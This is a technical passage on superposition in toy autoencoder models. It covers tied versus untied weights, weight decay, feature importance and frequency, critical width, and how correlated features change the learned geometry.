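x' = ReLU(VᵀWx + b)

With untied weights, feature i's own signal has the coefficient V_i·W_i, and feature j interferes with it through V_i·W_j. Interference doesn't have to be mutual, because V_i·W_j and V_j·W_i can differ.

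Elhage and colleagues tied the weights mainly to keep each feature's direction unambiguous, but used separate weights in a later model that computes absolute values. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), who included some of the same researchers, kept the tied model in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, but remarked that untied weights are probably more faithful to most real networks. In a real network, the layer that writes a feature and the later layers that read it usually have separate weights.

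Tying is still common. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the tied 2022 model as a test case. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) ties the weights of a related autoencoder and cites the advantage that the represented features and their arrangement can be read directly from the weights, which depends on the weights being tied.

### What a separate linear decoder gains

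With a linear output, untying the weights appears to help a great deal. Shi and colleagues compare tied and untied decoders for n directions of length 1 spread evenly over m dimensions. For independent features of equal variance, the total squared error, in units of that variance, is n(n − m)/m with the tied decoder and n − m with the best untied decoder. For the pentagon (n = 5, m = 2), the errors are 7.5 and 3.

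The best decoder for the pentagon is V = (2/5)W. It multiplies every entry of WᵀW by 2/5, so each feature comes back at 40% of its strength and the interference shrinks by the same factor. The lost signal contributes 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 to the error, and the remaining interference contributes 0.4² × 7.5 = 1.2.

A tied model gets the same matrix, and the same error of 3, by shortening its directions to squared length 2/5, as in the linear solution above. Untying therefore brings no superposition benefit here. The gap between 7.5 and 3 comes from holding the lengths at 1 and would not appear between two trained linear models.

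Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, separate the two effects by requiring every feature to be recovered at full strength, so that V_i·W_i = 1. The n diagonal entries of VᵀW then sum to n, and because the matrix has rank at most m, its squared entries sum to at least n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the interference, which is the same bound as for tied weights. An untied decoder can get below this bound only by shrinking the signal. In their example with three directions at 120 degrees, a decoder that returns the features at 5% or 10% of their strength has no interference coefficient above 0.05, but rescaling the outputs to full strength brings the largest one back to 0.5. They also found that a gradient optimizer shrinks the signals in this way when nothing holds them at full strength.

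Untying helps when the directions are unevenly spread. Take (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal direction halfway between them. A tied decoder has a total squared interference of 2. An untied decoder can read the first feature along (1, −1/3), which still returns it at full strength but overlaps less with the diagonal. Choosing the best reading direction for each feature lowers the total to 1.67. The minimum for either decoder is 1.5, which a tied decoder reaches when the three directions are evenly spread.

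### Ten features in three dimensions

With a ReLU output the sign of the interference matters, and here untying can change how many features fit. If there is no bias and only one feature is active at a time, a tied model can recover at most 2m features exactly, because no two of its directions may overlap positively. An untied model only needs

V_i·W_i = 1 and V_i·W_j ≤ 0 for every other j

The encoder directions W_i can have positive dot products with one another, as long as each decoder direction V_i has a positive dot product with its own W_i and a zero or negative dot product with every other encoder direction. Such a V_i exists whenever W_i is not a sum of the other encoder directions with non-negative coefficients.

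Untying the weights does not let the model separate more features in one or two dimensions. In a plane, feature i can be separated from the rest only if its two neighbours are at least 180 degrees apart, measured through W_i. Each gap between neighbouring directions counts towards two features, so these angles add up to 720 degrees across all features. At most four features can therefore have 180 degrees each, which equals the tied limit of 2m for m = 2.

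From three dimensions on there is no limit. Place the n encoder directions on a cone, with equally spaced angles θ_i:

W_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, 1)

V_i = a (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, −c), with c = cos(360°/n) and a = 1/(1 − c)

Then V_i·W_j = a (cos(θ_i − θ_j) − c). This is 1 for the feature itself, 0 for its two neighbours and negative for all the others. For ten features c is 0.81 and the decoder scale a is about 5.2. The coefficients depend only on how many steps apart two features are on the circle:

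| Steps apart | Encoder overlap W_i·W_j | Readout coefficient V_i·W_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the feature itself) | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −8.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −9.5 |

The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the untied model recovers all ten features exactly from three dimensions, at any strength, as long as they occur one at a time. A tied model without a bias would need five dimensions. These results come from a calculation, and no one seems to have published the construction for the toy model or checked whether training finds it.

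Representing the extra features requires large weights. Each V_i has length 6.7, and the scale a grows roughly as n²/20, so 100 features on the same cone would need a scale of about 500. Small disturbances of the hidden layer would then produce large errors.

The model also makes errors when two features are active together. It still reconstructs neighbours on the circle exactly, but they make up only 10 of the 45 pairs. In the other 35, each feature's output falls by at least 2.6 times the other's value, so if the two values are equal, both outputs are zero. With values uniform on [0,1], the squared error on an input with two active features averages 0.46, compared with 0.67 for a model that always outputs zero.

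Even so, the cone can have a lower loss when features are sparse. At a firing probability of 0.05, a tied model without a bias that stores six of the ten features as antipodal pairs and drops the other four has a loss of 0.069, while the cone's loss is below 0.047. The advantage disappears at a firing probability a little above 0.08. Training could also produce a gentler decoder than this one, which has a small error on single features but less error when two occur together.

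### A bias that grows with the input

Every W_i in the cone ends in 1, so the third hidden coordinate is the sum of all the active values. The decoder subtracts a multiple of this sum from every output, which works like a negative bias that grows with the strength of the input.

A tied model with an ordinary bias can do something similar, but only at a fixed strength. Henighan and colleagues trained the tied model on small datasets, and it memorized individual examples and placed them at the corners of a regular polygon. They note that with two hidden dimensions and unlimited numerical precision, the model can memorize any number of examples that are at right angles to one another and equal in length. They therefore rescaled all their training examples to length 1, which they say would have been unnecessary with untied weights.

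The same arrangement stores ten features in two dimensions if their values are always either 0 or 1, using vectors of squared length 5.2 and a bias of −4.2. If the values vary, the model outputs zero for any feature below 0.81 because the bias is fixed. Recovering every value exactly requires a bias of zero, so a tied model cannot exactly recover more than 2m varying features, even with a trainable bias.

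Exactness is a strict standard, though, and the difference shrinks in wider layers. The cone generalizes to W_i = (u_i, 1), where the u_i are directions of length 1 in m − 1 dimensions and c is the largest overlap between any two of them. The scale is still 1/(1 − c). In the 2022 experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the u_i would have 29 dimensions. Mathematicians know an arrangement of 891 directions in only 22 dimensions with no overlap above 1/4, so 400 features would fit with a scale of at most 4/3. An untied decoder of that moderate size could recover all 400 exactly, one at a time, compared with 60 for a tied one.

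A tied model could use the directions u_i with squared length 4/3 and a bias of −1/3. When only one feature is active, this bias also removes all the interference, but it shrinks the signal and sets values below 1/4 to zero. Each feature's recovery score R² is about 0.94 when features are very sparse, so the tied model also stores 400 features if the R² threshold for counting a feature as stored is lower than that. In a wide layer, tying the weights lowers accuracy by a few percent but does not prevent the model from storing many more than 2m features.

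### Why the encoder alone is not informative

Untying has a practical disadvantage for anyone who studies the trained model. For any invertible m-by-m matrix A, replacing W by AW and V by A⁻ᵀV (the inverse of A, transposed, times V) leaves the model's function unchanged, because

(A⁻ᵀV)ᵀ(AW) = VᵀA⁻¹AW = VᵀW

Elhage and colleagues used the same argument to explain why the individual coordinates of a word embedding have no special meaning. In a tied model, A can only rotate or reflect the hidden space, which preserves all lengths and angles. In an untied model, A can also stretch and shear the space, so lengths and angles within W are partly arbitrary.

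Suppose an untied model starts with V = W and stores five features as a pentagon. Dividing the second hidden coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second row of V by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But two features that were 144 degrees apart in the encoder are now 34 degrees apart. The share of directions longer than 1/2 falls from 1 to 3/5, and the participation ratio r falls from 5 to 3.4. Someone who computed these measures from W would conclude that the model had dropped features.

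The matrix to inspect is therefore VᵀW, because its entries are the actual signal and interference coefficients and do not depend on A. In the encoder, exactly opposite directions stay exactly opposite under any A, and zero directions stay zero, but nearly opposite directions can end up at almost any angle.

This affects how to interpret *Hidden not Deleted*, whose model has separate encoder and decoder weights. In its 100 antipodal models, the paper fixed the encoder and trained the decoder freely. The angle between the two features' decoder directions varied from model to model and did not determine whether a feature still raised its own output, so the paper measured that directly from V_i·W_i.

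### What weight decay does to the two matrices

Many pairs of matrices give the same function, so something else in the training has to determine which pair is learned. Weight decay does this if it acts on both matrices. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) derives this for models without a ReLU. In the smallest case, with one input and one hidden unit, the error is lowest whenever the two weights multiply to 1, so 1 and 1 is as good as 10 and 0.1. Adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss makes the first pair better, since its squares sum to 2 and those of the second sum to 100.01. For a small λ, the minimum has two equal weights whose product is slightly below 1.

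In a linear model with L2 decay on both the encoder and the decoder, the encoder is provably the transpose of the decoder wherever the penalized loss has zero gradient. The decay thus ties the weights, even though the architecture does not require it. Penalizing only the size of the product of the two matrices does not tie them, because the product stays the same when the encoder is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse.

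Kunin and colleagues' work began with an earlier paper's report that linear autoencoders recover the individual principal directions of the data, although the unpenalized loss determines only the space these directions span. They looked at the code and found that the training used L2 regularization, which explained the result. The earlier paper's author retracted the theorem after corresponding with them.

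With a ReLU output, only part of this result carries over. The reconstruction error still depends on W and V only through VᵀW. Setting the gradients for both matrices to zero, with the same decay on each, gives

WWᵀ = VVᵀ

The encoder and decoder are then balanced: they have the same total size and distribute it over the hidden dimensions in the same way. But they need not be equal. In the cone with ten features, the balanced version is

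W_i = (√a cos θ_i, √a sin θ_i, √(ac))

V_i = (√a cos θ_i, √a sin θ_i, −√(ac))

which differ in the sign of the last coordinate. This version has exactly the same readout coefficients as before. The squared weights of both matrices add up to 189, down from 474 for the original version. Ten features stored as antipodal pairs in five dimensions need only 20, so strong decay would discourage the cone, but it would not turn the cone into a tied model. No tied model can reproduce it, because WᵀW never has a negative eigenvalue and the cone's VᵀW has one.

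Balancing removes all the freedom in A except rotations and reflections, so the lengths and angles in W become well defined again. They still do not show how much features interfere. In the balanced cone, neighbouring features are 27 degrees apart in the encoder and do not interfere, while features on opposite sides of the circle are 96 degrees apart and interfere most.

Without weight decay, the result depends on where training starts. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps the difference WWᵀ − VVᵀ constant, so a model that starts with small weights ends up nearly balanced. The difference does not stay constant with larger steps, or with optimizers whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates, such as Adam. Researchers who compare encoders from untied models should therefore report the training setup.

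### What trained untied models learn

The best evidence on large untied models comes from *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024). They describe their model as the 2022 model, but it has separate encoder and decoder matrices. They trained it with Adam on up to 8,192 features with equal importance and firing probability and values uniform on [0,1], and varied the sparsity and the ratio m/n. The ReLU models had much lower losses than linear ones over most of this range, so superposition does not need tied weights.

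Cowsik and colleagues analysed the product of the two matrices, which avoids the ambiguity described above. As n grew, the product became statistically uniform. In a model with 512 features and p = 0.045, for example, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29, the biases were all close to −0.18, and the off-diagonal entries looked like random noise around zero. With so many features, the interference on each output is a sum of many small terms and approaches a normal distribution, so only its mean and variance matter. The bias can offset the mean.

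To find the best possible product, they minimized this variance. After rescaling the diagonal to 1, the average variance of the interference is at least

((4p − 3p²)/12)(n/m − 1)

The bound depends on the same limit on squared entries that Borobia and colleagues use. A product reaches the bound only if it is symmetric, has rank m and has equal nonzero eigenvalues. Setting V = W, with evenly spread directions of equal length, meets all these conditions, so a tied model can also represent the best solution in this setting.

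"The Persian Rug" then builds such a solution by hand from m rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to each other. It optimizes only the overall scale and a common bias. The loss is essentially the same as that of the trained models, even though the individual weights look quite different. This suggests that the separate decoder didn't help the trained models, except perhaps by making a good solution easier to find.

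Their analysis also bounds how much a better output function could reduce the loss. When p is much smaller than m/n, the loss is proportional to p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for any function that acts on each output separately or selects among the outputs. The remaining error comes mostly from noise in the values of active features, so detecting more accurately which features are active cannot remove it.

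These results are compatible with the cone because the two apply to different data. In the model with 512 features, about 23 are active on a typical input, and large negative coefficients would erase nearly all of them. The cone is useful only when one or very few features are active at a time. In the balanced ten-feature version, the squared interference coefficients on one output add up to about 315, whereas the smallest possible total for ten features in three dimensions is 2.3. The ReLU removes this interference as long as no other feature is active.

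Small untied models come closer to the conditions that favor the cone, and there is only one relevant set of results for them. *Hidden not Deleted* trained 1,200 models with a free encoder and measured how often two chosen features became antipodal, defined as a cosine below −0.9 between their encoder directions. This happened in 5.4% of runs when the features occurred independently, and in 48.3% when a gate suppressed their co-occurrence as far as the experiment allowed.

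The 5.4% isn't evidence that untied models avoid antipodal pairs. In a model with 16 features, like the paper's base model, two given features would have only a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of being partners even if every feature had a partner. The increase to 48.3% shows that separate weights do not stop pairs from forming when two features rarely occur together. But the gate also changed how often each feature occurred, and the cosine of −0.9 depends on the encoder's arbitrary coordinates. The sweep did not include tied models.

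*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also compares tied and untied weights, but in sparse autoencoders, using features that tend to occur together. With such features, an autoencoder's unit for a general feature may fail to activate on some inputs that contain that feature, an error called absorption. Tying the encoder and decoder weights eliminated absorption in these toy settings. However, a sparse autoencoder expands a layer's activations into a larger set of units, under a penalty for using many of them, so this result isn't direct evidence of how a narrow layer stores its features.

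No published work seems to have trained tied and untied versions of the standard toy model on the same data and measured VᵀW in both. There is good evidence that superposition survives untying, but it is much less certain whether untying changes its amount or shape, especially for very sparse features. It is especially doubtful that the long plateau at half a dimension per feature would survive, because with three or more dimensions, the limit of 2m features in m dimensions does not apply to an untied decoder. Retraining the 400-feature, 30-dimension model with a separate decoder would show whether the plateau is an artifact of tying.

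## Importance weights and feature statistics

The plateau at half a dimension per feature comes from a run in which all 400 features were equally important, equally frequent and independent of one another. Features of real data have none of these properties. Some affect the loss more than others, some occur far more often, and many tend to occur together. Researchers commonly use three forms of importance and frequency:

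| Form | Where it appears | What differs between features |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric importance | 0.7^i for 20 features in 5 dimensions; 0.9^i for 80 features in 20 | The weight of each feature's error |
| Equal importance | 400 features in 30 dimensions | Nothing |
| Equal importance, power-law firing probabilities | p_i proportional to i^−ε, for 10,000 features | How often each feature occurs |

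Geometric weights fall off steeply. With 0.7^i, the most important of 20 features counts about 880 times as much as the least important, and with 0.9^i the ratio across 80 features is about 4,100. Elhage and colleagues switched to 0.9^i to allow for the larger number of features. Since 0.9⁴ is 0.66, close to 0.7, importance falls about as much over four steps in the larger model as over one step in the smaller model. This probably explains why the larger model's results looked like a scaled-up version of the smaller one's.

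In the power-law form, the exponent ε controls how uneven the frequencies are. Across 10,000 features, ε = 0.2 makes the most frequent feature about six times as common as the rarest, and ε = 1 makes it 10,000 times as common.

Language model training doesn't use explicit importance weights. In toy models, they represent how much an error on a feature increases the final loss. This effect is hard to measure, whereas the frequency of a word is easy to count. The two-feature example shows how far importance can substitute for frequency.

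### When a less important feature is worth storing

Give the second feature in that example importance I₂ instead of 1. Dropping it then costs I₂(p/3 − p²/4), while storing both features as an antipodal pair costs p²(1 + I₂)/6. The pair has the lower loss when

I₂ > 2p/(4 − 5p)

The threshold is 0.057 at p = 0.1 and 0.67 at p = 0.5. By symmetry, the second feature occupies the whole dimension when I₂ exceeds the inverse of the threshold, which is 17.5 at p = 0.1 and 1.5 at p = 0.5. At p = 4/7 both limits equal 1, so no range of I₂ remains in which the features share the dimension.

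Elhage and colleagues mapped this range by training ten models at each point, varying I₂ from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point, they discarded the model with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The phase diagram shows whether the model drops the second feature, stores it in a shared dimension or gives it the dimension to itself. These outcomes occupy distinct regions in both the trained and the calculated diagrams.

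A second diagram covers three features in two dimensions, again varying the importance I of one "extra" feature. The model can now also pair the other two features and give the extra one its own dimension. Under the same assumptions, pairing the extra feature with another gives a loss of p²(1 + I)/6, and pairing the other two gives p²/3, so the extra feature shares a dimension only when I is below 1. At p = 0.1, it shares when I is between 0.057 and 1, compared with 0.057 and 17.5 when only one dimension is available. A phase boundary therefore depends on the numbers of features and dimensions, and a ratio found in one model may not hold in another.

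The calculated version of this diagram leaves out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane equally. This omission makes no difference for sparse features of equal importance. With zero biases and lengths of 1, the triangle's loss is about 3p²/8, an eighth higher than that of a pair plus a lone feature. The gap is small enough that training could easily settle on either arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had considered the equilateral triangle the best arrangement for three such features.

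The threshold also explains the order in which features began to share dimensions in the run with 20 features, five dimensions and importance 0.7^i. A dense model stores features 1 to 5. The cheapest way to add feature 6 is to make feature 5 share its dimension, because feature 5 has the lowest importance of those already stored. Feature 7 then costs feature 4 its own dimension, and so on. If antipodal pairs are the only form of sharing, each step lowers the loss once p falls below a certain value:

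| Pair added | Ratio of importances | Sharing pays below p = |
|---|---|---|
| Features 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Features 4 and 7 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Features 3 and 8 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Features 2 and 9 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Features 1 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

This matches the trained models, in which the least important stored features shared first and the most important last. When all features are equally important, every ratio is 1, so sharing becomes worthwhile for all dimensions at the same point, p = 4/7. Geometric weights therefore turn one abrupt change into a series of smaller ones. They affect which features share and when, but features also share when their importance is equal.

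### Rare features and unimportant features

A feature contributes little to the loss if it is unimportant and also if it is rare. These two properties nevertheless have different effects on superposition. With firing probabilities p₁ and p₂, dropping the second feature costs I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4), and sharing costs p₁p₂(1 + I₂)/6. The gain from sharing can be expressed as the first loss divided by the second:

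gain = I₂(4 − 3p₂) / (2p₁(1 + I₂))

This ratio barely depends on the frequency p₂. Dropping a rarer feature adds less to the loss, but a rarer feature is also active together with its partner less often, which reduces interference, and these effects nearly cancel. The second feature's importance does not cancel, because errors on the first feature keep their full weight however unimportant the second is.

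| Second feature | Loss if dropped | Loss if shared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ = 0.1, I₂ = 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 9.3 |
| Ten times rarer: p₂ = 0.01, I₂ = 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 9.9 |
| Ten times less important: p₂ = 0.1, I₂ = 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | 1.7 |

Dropping the rare feature increases the loss about as much as dropping the unimportant one. But if the model can store only one of them alongside feature 1, storing the rare one gives a lower loss. With p₁ = 0.1, pairing feature 1 with a feature of importance 1 lowers the loss however rare that second feature is, but pairing it with a feature of importance below about 0.05 never does.

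This holds for antipodal pairs, where features interfere only when they occur together. The pentagon is different because its neighbouring features interfere even when only one is present. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in their regular pentagon. When that feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the rare feature. The change was abrupt because the losses of the two arrangements crossed at that point.

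The calculation for the very sparse pentagon in the section on the bias roughly shows where this happens. With a bias of −0.2, each active feature adds 0.018 to the loss on average, while a dropped feature adds 1/3 each time it occurs. If the pentagon stayed regular, storing the fifth feature would stop reducing the loss when its frequency fell below about 23% of the others'. Stretching the pentagon lowers this figure and collisions raise it. Lowering the fifth feature's importance instead of its frequency gives the same 23%, because the feature disturbs its neighbours as much as they disturb it. Importance and frequency are therefore interchangeable when features interfere one at a time, but not when the only errors come from collisions.

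### Allocating dimensions by marginal loss

Scherlis and colleagues treat the same trade-offs, for any number of features, as an allocation problem. The model divides m dimensions among the features, and feature i gets a share D_i between 0 and 1. At the best allocation, all features with a partial share have the same marginal benefit, which is the fall in loss per unit of added dimension. Otherwise, moving part of a dimension from one feature to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit at D_i = 1 is above this common level, and nothing if its marginal benefit at D_i = 0 is below it.

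Whether features share dimensions therefore depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more of a dimension. If it falls, several features can reach the same marginal benefit and share dimensions. If it rises, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension each and the others none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for the squared version of their own model. Its target is y = Σ v_i x_i², and the coefficient v_i serves as the importance of feature i. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

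L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by its squared variance. A high kurtosis means that a feature is usually close to its average and occasionally far from it. It increases the weight of the first sum, which measures how well the model captures each feature, relative to the interference in the second.

When the features' kurtosis κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a cutoff that depends on the number of dimensions. Features above this range each get a full dimension, and those below it get none. The range shrinks to a point at κ = 3, and below 3 it never helps to give a feature part of a dimension.

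Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and uniform on an interval centered at zero when it is nonzero, has kurtosis κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, so among features that share dimensions, the most important can be up to 8.5 times as important as the least important.

The threshold of 3 does not carry over to the standard toy model. Features there are never negative, and their kurtosis around the mean reaches 3 at p ≈ 0.41, but storing two equally important features as an antipodal pair gives a lower loss than dropping one of them at any p below 0.57. Shi and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the centring of the features and on the objective. The rule about marginal benefits probably does carry over, because its derivation assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every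 permitted allocation can be realized by some arrangement of directions.

With six features in three dimensions, the standard model can make even a far more important feature share dimensions with others, whereas the squared model always gives a feature its own dimension if its coefficient is at least 2.5 times that of the others, however sparse the features are.

Scherlis and colleagues also proved that if an arrangement uses all m dimensions fully, its features fall into blocks that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and within each block the squared length of a feature's direction is proportional to its share D_i. Small polytopes, such as triangles and antipodal pairs, are small blocks. The standard model often forms many small blocks, whereas the squared model always put its superposed features into one large, less regular block.

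Scherlis and colleagues attribute this to the lengths. In the squared model, the best lengths are already proportional to the shares, so using one large block does not raise the loss. The standard model may need lengths that vary more freely, which separate blocks allow. That explanation seems weaker for the run with 400 equal features, because one large block could give all of them the same length. The sign of the overlaps may matter more. For given lengths and shares, the squared model has the same loss however the directions are arranged, so a regular shape does not lower it. A ReLU output removes only negative interference, so arrangements such as antipodal pairs can lower the standard model's loss.

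Block size matters for interpreting a network because a suitable rotation can make each neuron respond to only a few features if all blocks are small, but no rotation can do this for a large block.

### Why identical features do not all get stored

Models drop some features even when the importance weights are all equal. In the 2022 run with 400 equally weighted features, the values of D_i included a cluster at zero. Guo and colleagues studied the effect systematically with up to 65,536 features.

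Guo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 equally frequent features, each with importance 1 and values uniform on [0,2] when present. All direction vectors started with length 1. In narrow models, training still produced two groups: stored features, whose directions had nearly equal, substantial length, and the rest, whose directions had almost none. As the width m increased, the stored group grew until it included every feature. Weight decay can also control how many features a model stores, but it did not cause this split because the models were trained without it.

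Interference explains why the model benefits from leaving some features out. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, roughly its average squared value. Storing r features exposes each of them to noise that grows in proportion to r/m, so the total cost of noise grows as r²/m. For very sparse features with this distribution of values, the approximation by Guo and colleagues gives the total loss

L ≈ (2/3) p² log(1/p) · r²/m + (4/3) p (n − r)

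using natural logarithms. The best number of stored features is then

r = m / (p log(1/p))

or n, if that is smaller. An additional feature both suffers from noise and adds noise to all the others. The model therefore stops storing features at half the number at which storing and dropping would cost the same on average.

Setting r equal to n gives the critical width, at which the model has just enough room for every feature. Written in terms of Ē = pn, the average number of active features per input, it is

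m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē)

For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the formula gives an m* of about 265. This is close but somewhat low, since Guo and colleagues treat trained models of width 350 and above as storing every feature. They derived the formula for the limit where many features are active but the total number is far larger, and they report that it mispredicts the effect of changing the spread of the feature values. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

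The formula for r also fits an earlier result. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that the number of stored features doubled when the number of dimensions doubled and hardly depended on n, as long as n was much larger than m. In the formula, r is likewise proportional to m and independent of n until the model has stored every feature. The proportionality is only approximate at the sizes Guo and colleagues tested, where the number of stored features per dimension peaked near the critical width.

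Uneven frequencies raise the critical width. When firing probabilities follow a power law, the model tends to store frequent features first, so it needs more dimensions before it stores the rarest ones. The loss still falls as the frequencies become more uneven, because frequent features take up more space and are subject to less interference. Frequency can therefore rank features without importance weights.

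Features split cleanly into two groups, stored and dropped, only up to an exponent ε of about 1. At ε = 2, lengths vary continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, so no length clearly separates stored features from dropped ones. Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so features of text could well lie close to the point where the split disappears and a length threshold can no longer be used to count stored features.

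### From polytopes to near-random overlaps

The regular shapes in the 2022 paper also depend on the size of the model and the number of features present at once. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of its authors, reported that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for the same dimensions, especially when features were very sparse. They called this competition "pressure". Longer training also seemed to produce cleaner shapes. They had looked into this only briefly and said it needed more investigation.

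Pressure alone does not guarantee small polytopes. At n = 10,000, Guo and colleagues found overlaps much closer to those of random directions. They measured these overlaps in a variant of the model that forces all directions to have the same length. The variant closely matched the original model once the original stored every feature. The mean squared overlap was at the theoretical minimum of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For m = 1,000, the typical overlap is therefore 0.03, compared with overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 in the pentagon.

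The number of active features probably accounts for the difference. If only one or two features are active, the loss depends on which features interfere, and confining interference to small groups helps. If 50 are active, the loss depends mostly on the variance of the total interference, as in the large untied models of Cowsik and colleagues, and many arrangements have nearly the same variance.

The overlaps are not completely random, however. As m/n increases, the distribution of the interference becomes skewed. Compared with a normal distribution of the same variance, it has fewer of the large positive errors that can pass through the ReLU. The output function therefore still influences the arrangement in a large model, but as a slight skew across thousands of overlaps instead of a visible shape.

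In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe both extremes using the m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ, which stays the same when the features are reordered. F multiplies every vector in the plane of a triangle with directions of length 1 by 3/2, and every vector on the line of an antipodal pair by 2. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the D_i of the features in those shapes. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when a model uses its dimensions fully, each feature lies entirely in one such subspace, and the features in a subspace spread their squared lengths evenly over all its directions.

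This is close to the block result of Scherlis and colleagues and has the same limit. Thousands of directions spread evenly over one large space satisfy the condition as well as a collection of triangles and pairs does. Full use of the dimensions explains why shapes sit at right angles to each other when there are several, but not why training produces small shapes. No one seems to have published a series of models with increasing numbers of active features to show where the polytopes disappear.

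### Features that occur together

All the results so far are for independent or nearly independent features. Correlations change which arrangement is best, even for two features in one dimension. The model makes errors on an antipodal pair when both features are present, and on a merged pair, like McGrath's "confused" features, when the two values differ. The following losses are calculated for equal importance, p = 0.1 and zero biases.

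| How the two features occur | Antipodal pair | Merged pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.033 |
| Independently | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| Always together, with independent values | 0.033 | 0.0083 |
| Always together, with the same value | 0.067 | 0 |

Storing one feature and outputting the other's average gives a loss of 0.031 in every row. Merging works perfectly when the features are always equal, but very badly when they never occur together. In the last row, half of each output comes from the feature itself and half from the interference, so the interference helps the reconstruction.

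Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence between features. In correlated sets, all features were present or absent together, but their values were independent. In anticorrelated sets, at most one feature could be present at a time. Models tended to store correlated features at right angles, even when the model as a whole was in superposition. When there wasn't enough room for that, they placed correlated features close together, and with still less room they merged them into a single direction. They tended to place anticorrelated features opposite each other.

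One experiment placed three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved together until the model was equivalent to principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies, with sparsity favoring superposition and correlation favoring principal components.

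Prieto and colleagues argue that this contrast comes partly from the artificial data. In the 2022 setup, no small set of principal components captured most of the variation, so projecting onto a few of them made correlated features indistinguishable. Real data often vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which makes linear superposition possible. If the features vary along at most m directions, the interference on a centred feature x_i in the best linear model is (1 − ‖W_i‖²)x_i, which has the same sign as the feature.

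Superposition requires sparsity when features are independent, but not when they are correlated strongly enough. Suppose 12 features vary in a circular pattern that has only two independent directions. The best linear model gives each feature a squared length of 2/12, so one sixth of each output comes from the feature's own signal and five sixths come from the other 11 features. The total is correct, even without sparse inputs or a ReLU.

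To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the standard tied model on text from Wikipedia. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing very common ones such as prepositions, and was 1 if the word occurred in a passage and 0 otherwise. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them.

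In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the circle reflects these correlations. A separately trained linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards December, so the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

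The model reconstructed some words almost entirely from their context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model barely reconstructed it, but on real passages the word's R² was above 0.5. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. In similar passages without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal from the other words. The same feature can therefore benefit from helpful interference and have harmful interference filtered out.

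These results agree with the 2022 experiments about what models do as space runs out. The months, too, moved towards right angles as Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, at a smaller width than the Roman numerals did. But when space is short, the features form clusters and circles instead of separate polytopes. The polytopes' regularity depends on features being independent and interchangeable, which features in text are not, so the polytopes are largely an artifact of the data, while superposition is not. The experiment is limited because it uses only tied weights and treats each word as a feature by definition. Prieto and colleagues also have no general rule for when interference helps and when the model must filter it out.

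Correlation between features can make storage harder. Guo and colleagues kept all features interchangeable but made the number of active features vary more from one input to the next. This increased the critical width, and it also increased the loss in models wide enough to store every feature. Inputs with unusually many active features produce more interference, and this setup has no stable groups of features that a model could arrange to reduce it. Correlation helps when one feature predicts particular others, but it may only add noise when it makes many features occur at once.

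A circle of directions can also arise without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, on data where no pair of cities was correlated. The network arranged the cities as a map because it had learned two numbers for each city that work like coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions for these two numbers, and to 22% when they removed those directions. Networks that learn modular addition form circles for a similar reason. These networks represent a few continuous quantities, which need no superposition. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether neighbours on a circle also occur together in the data before treating the circle as a sign of superposition.

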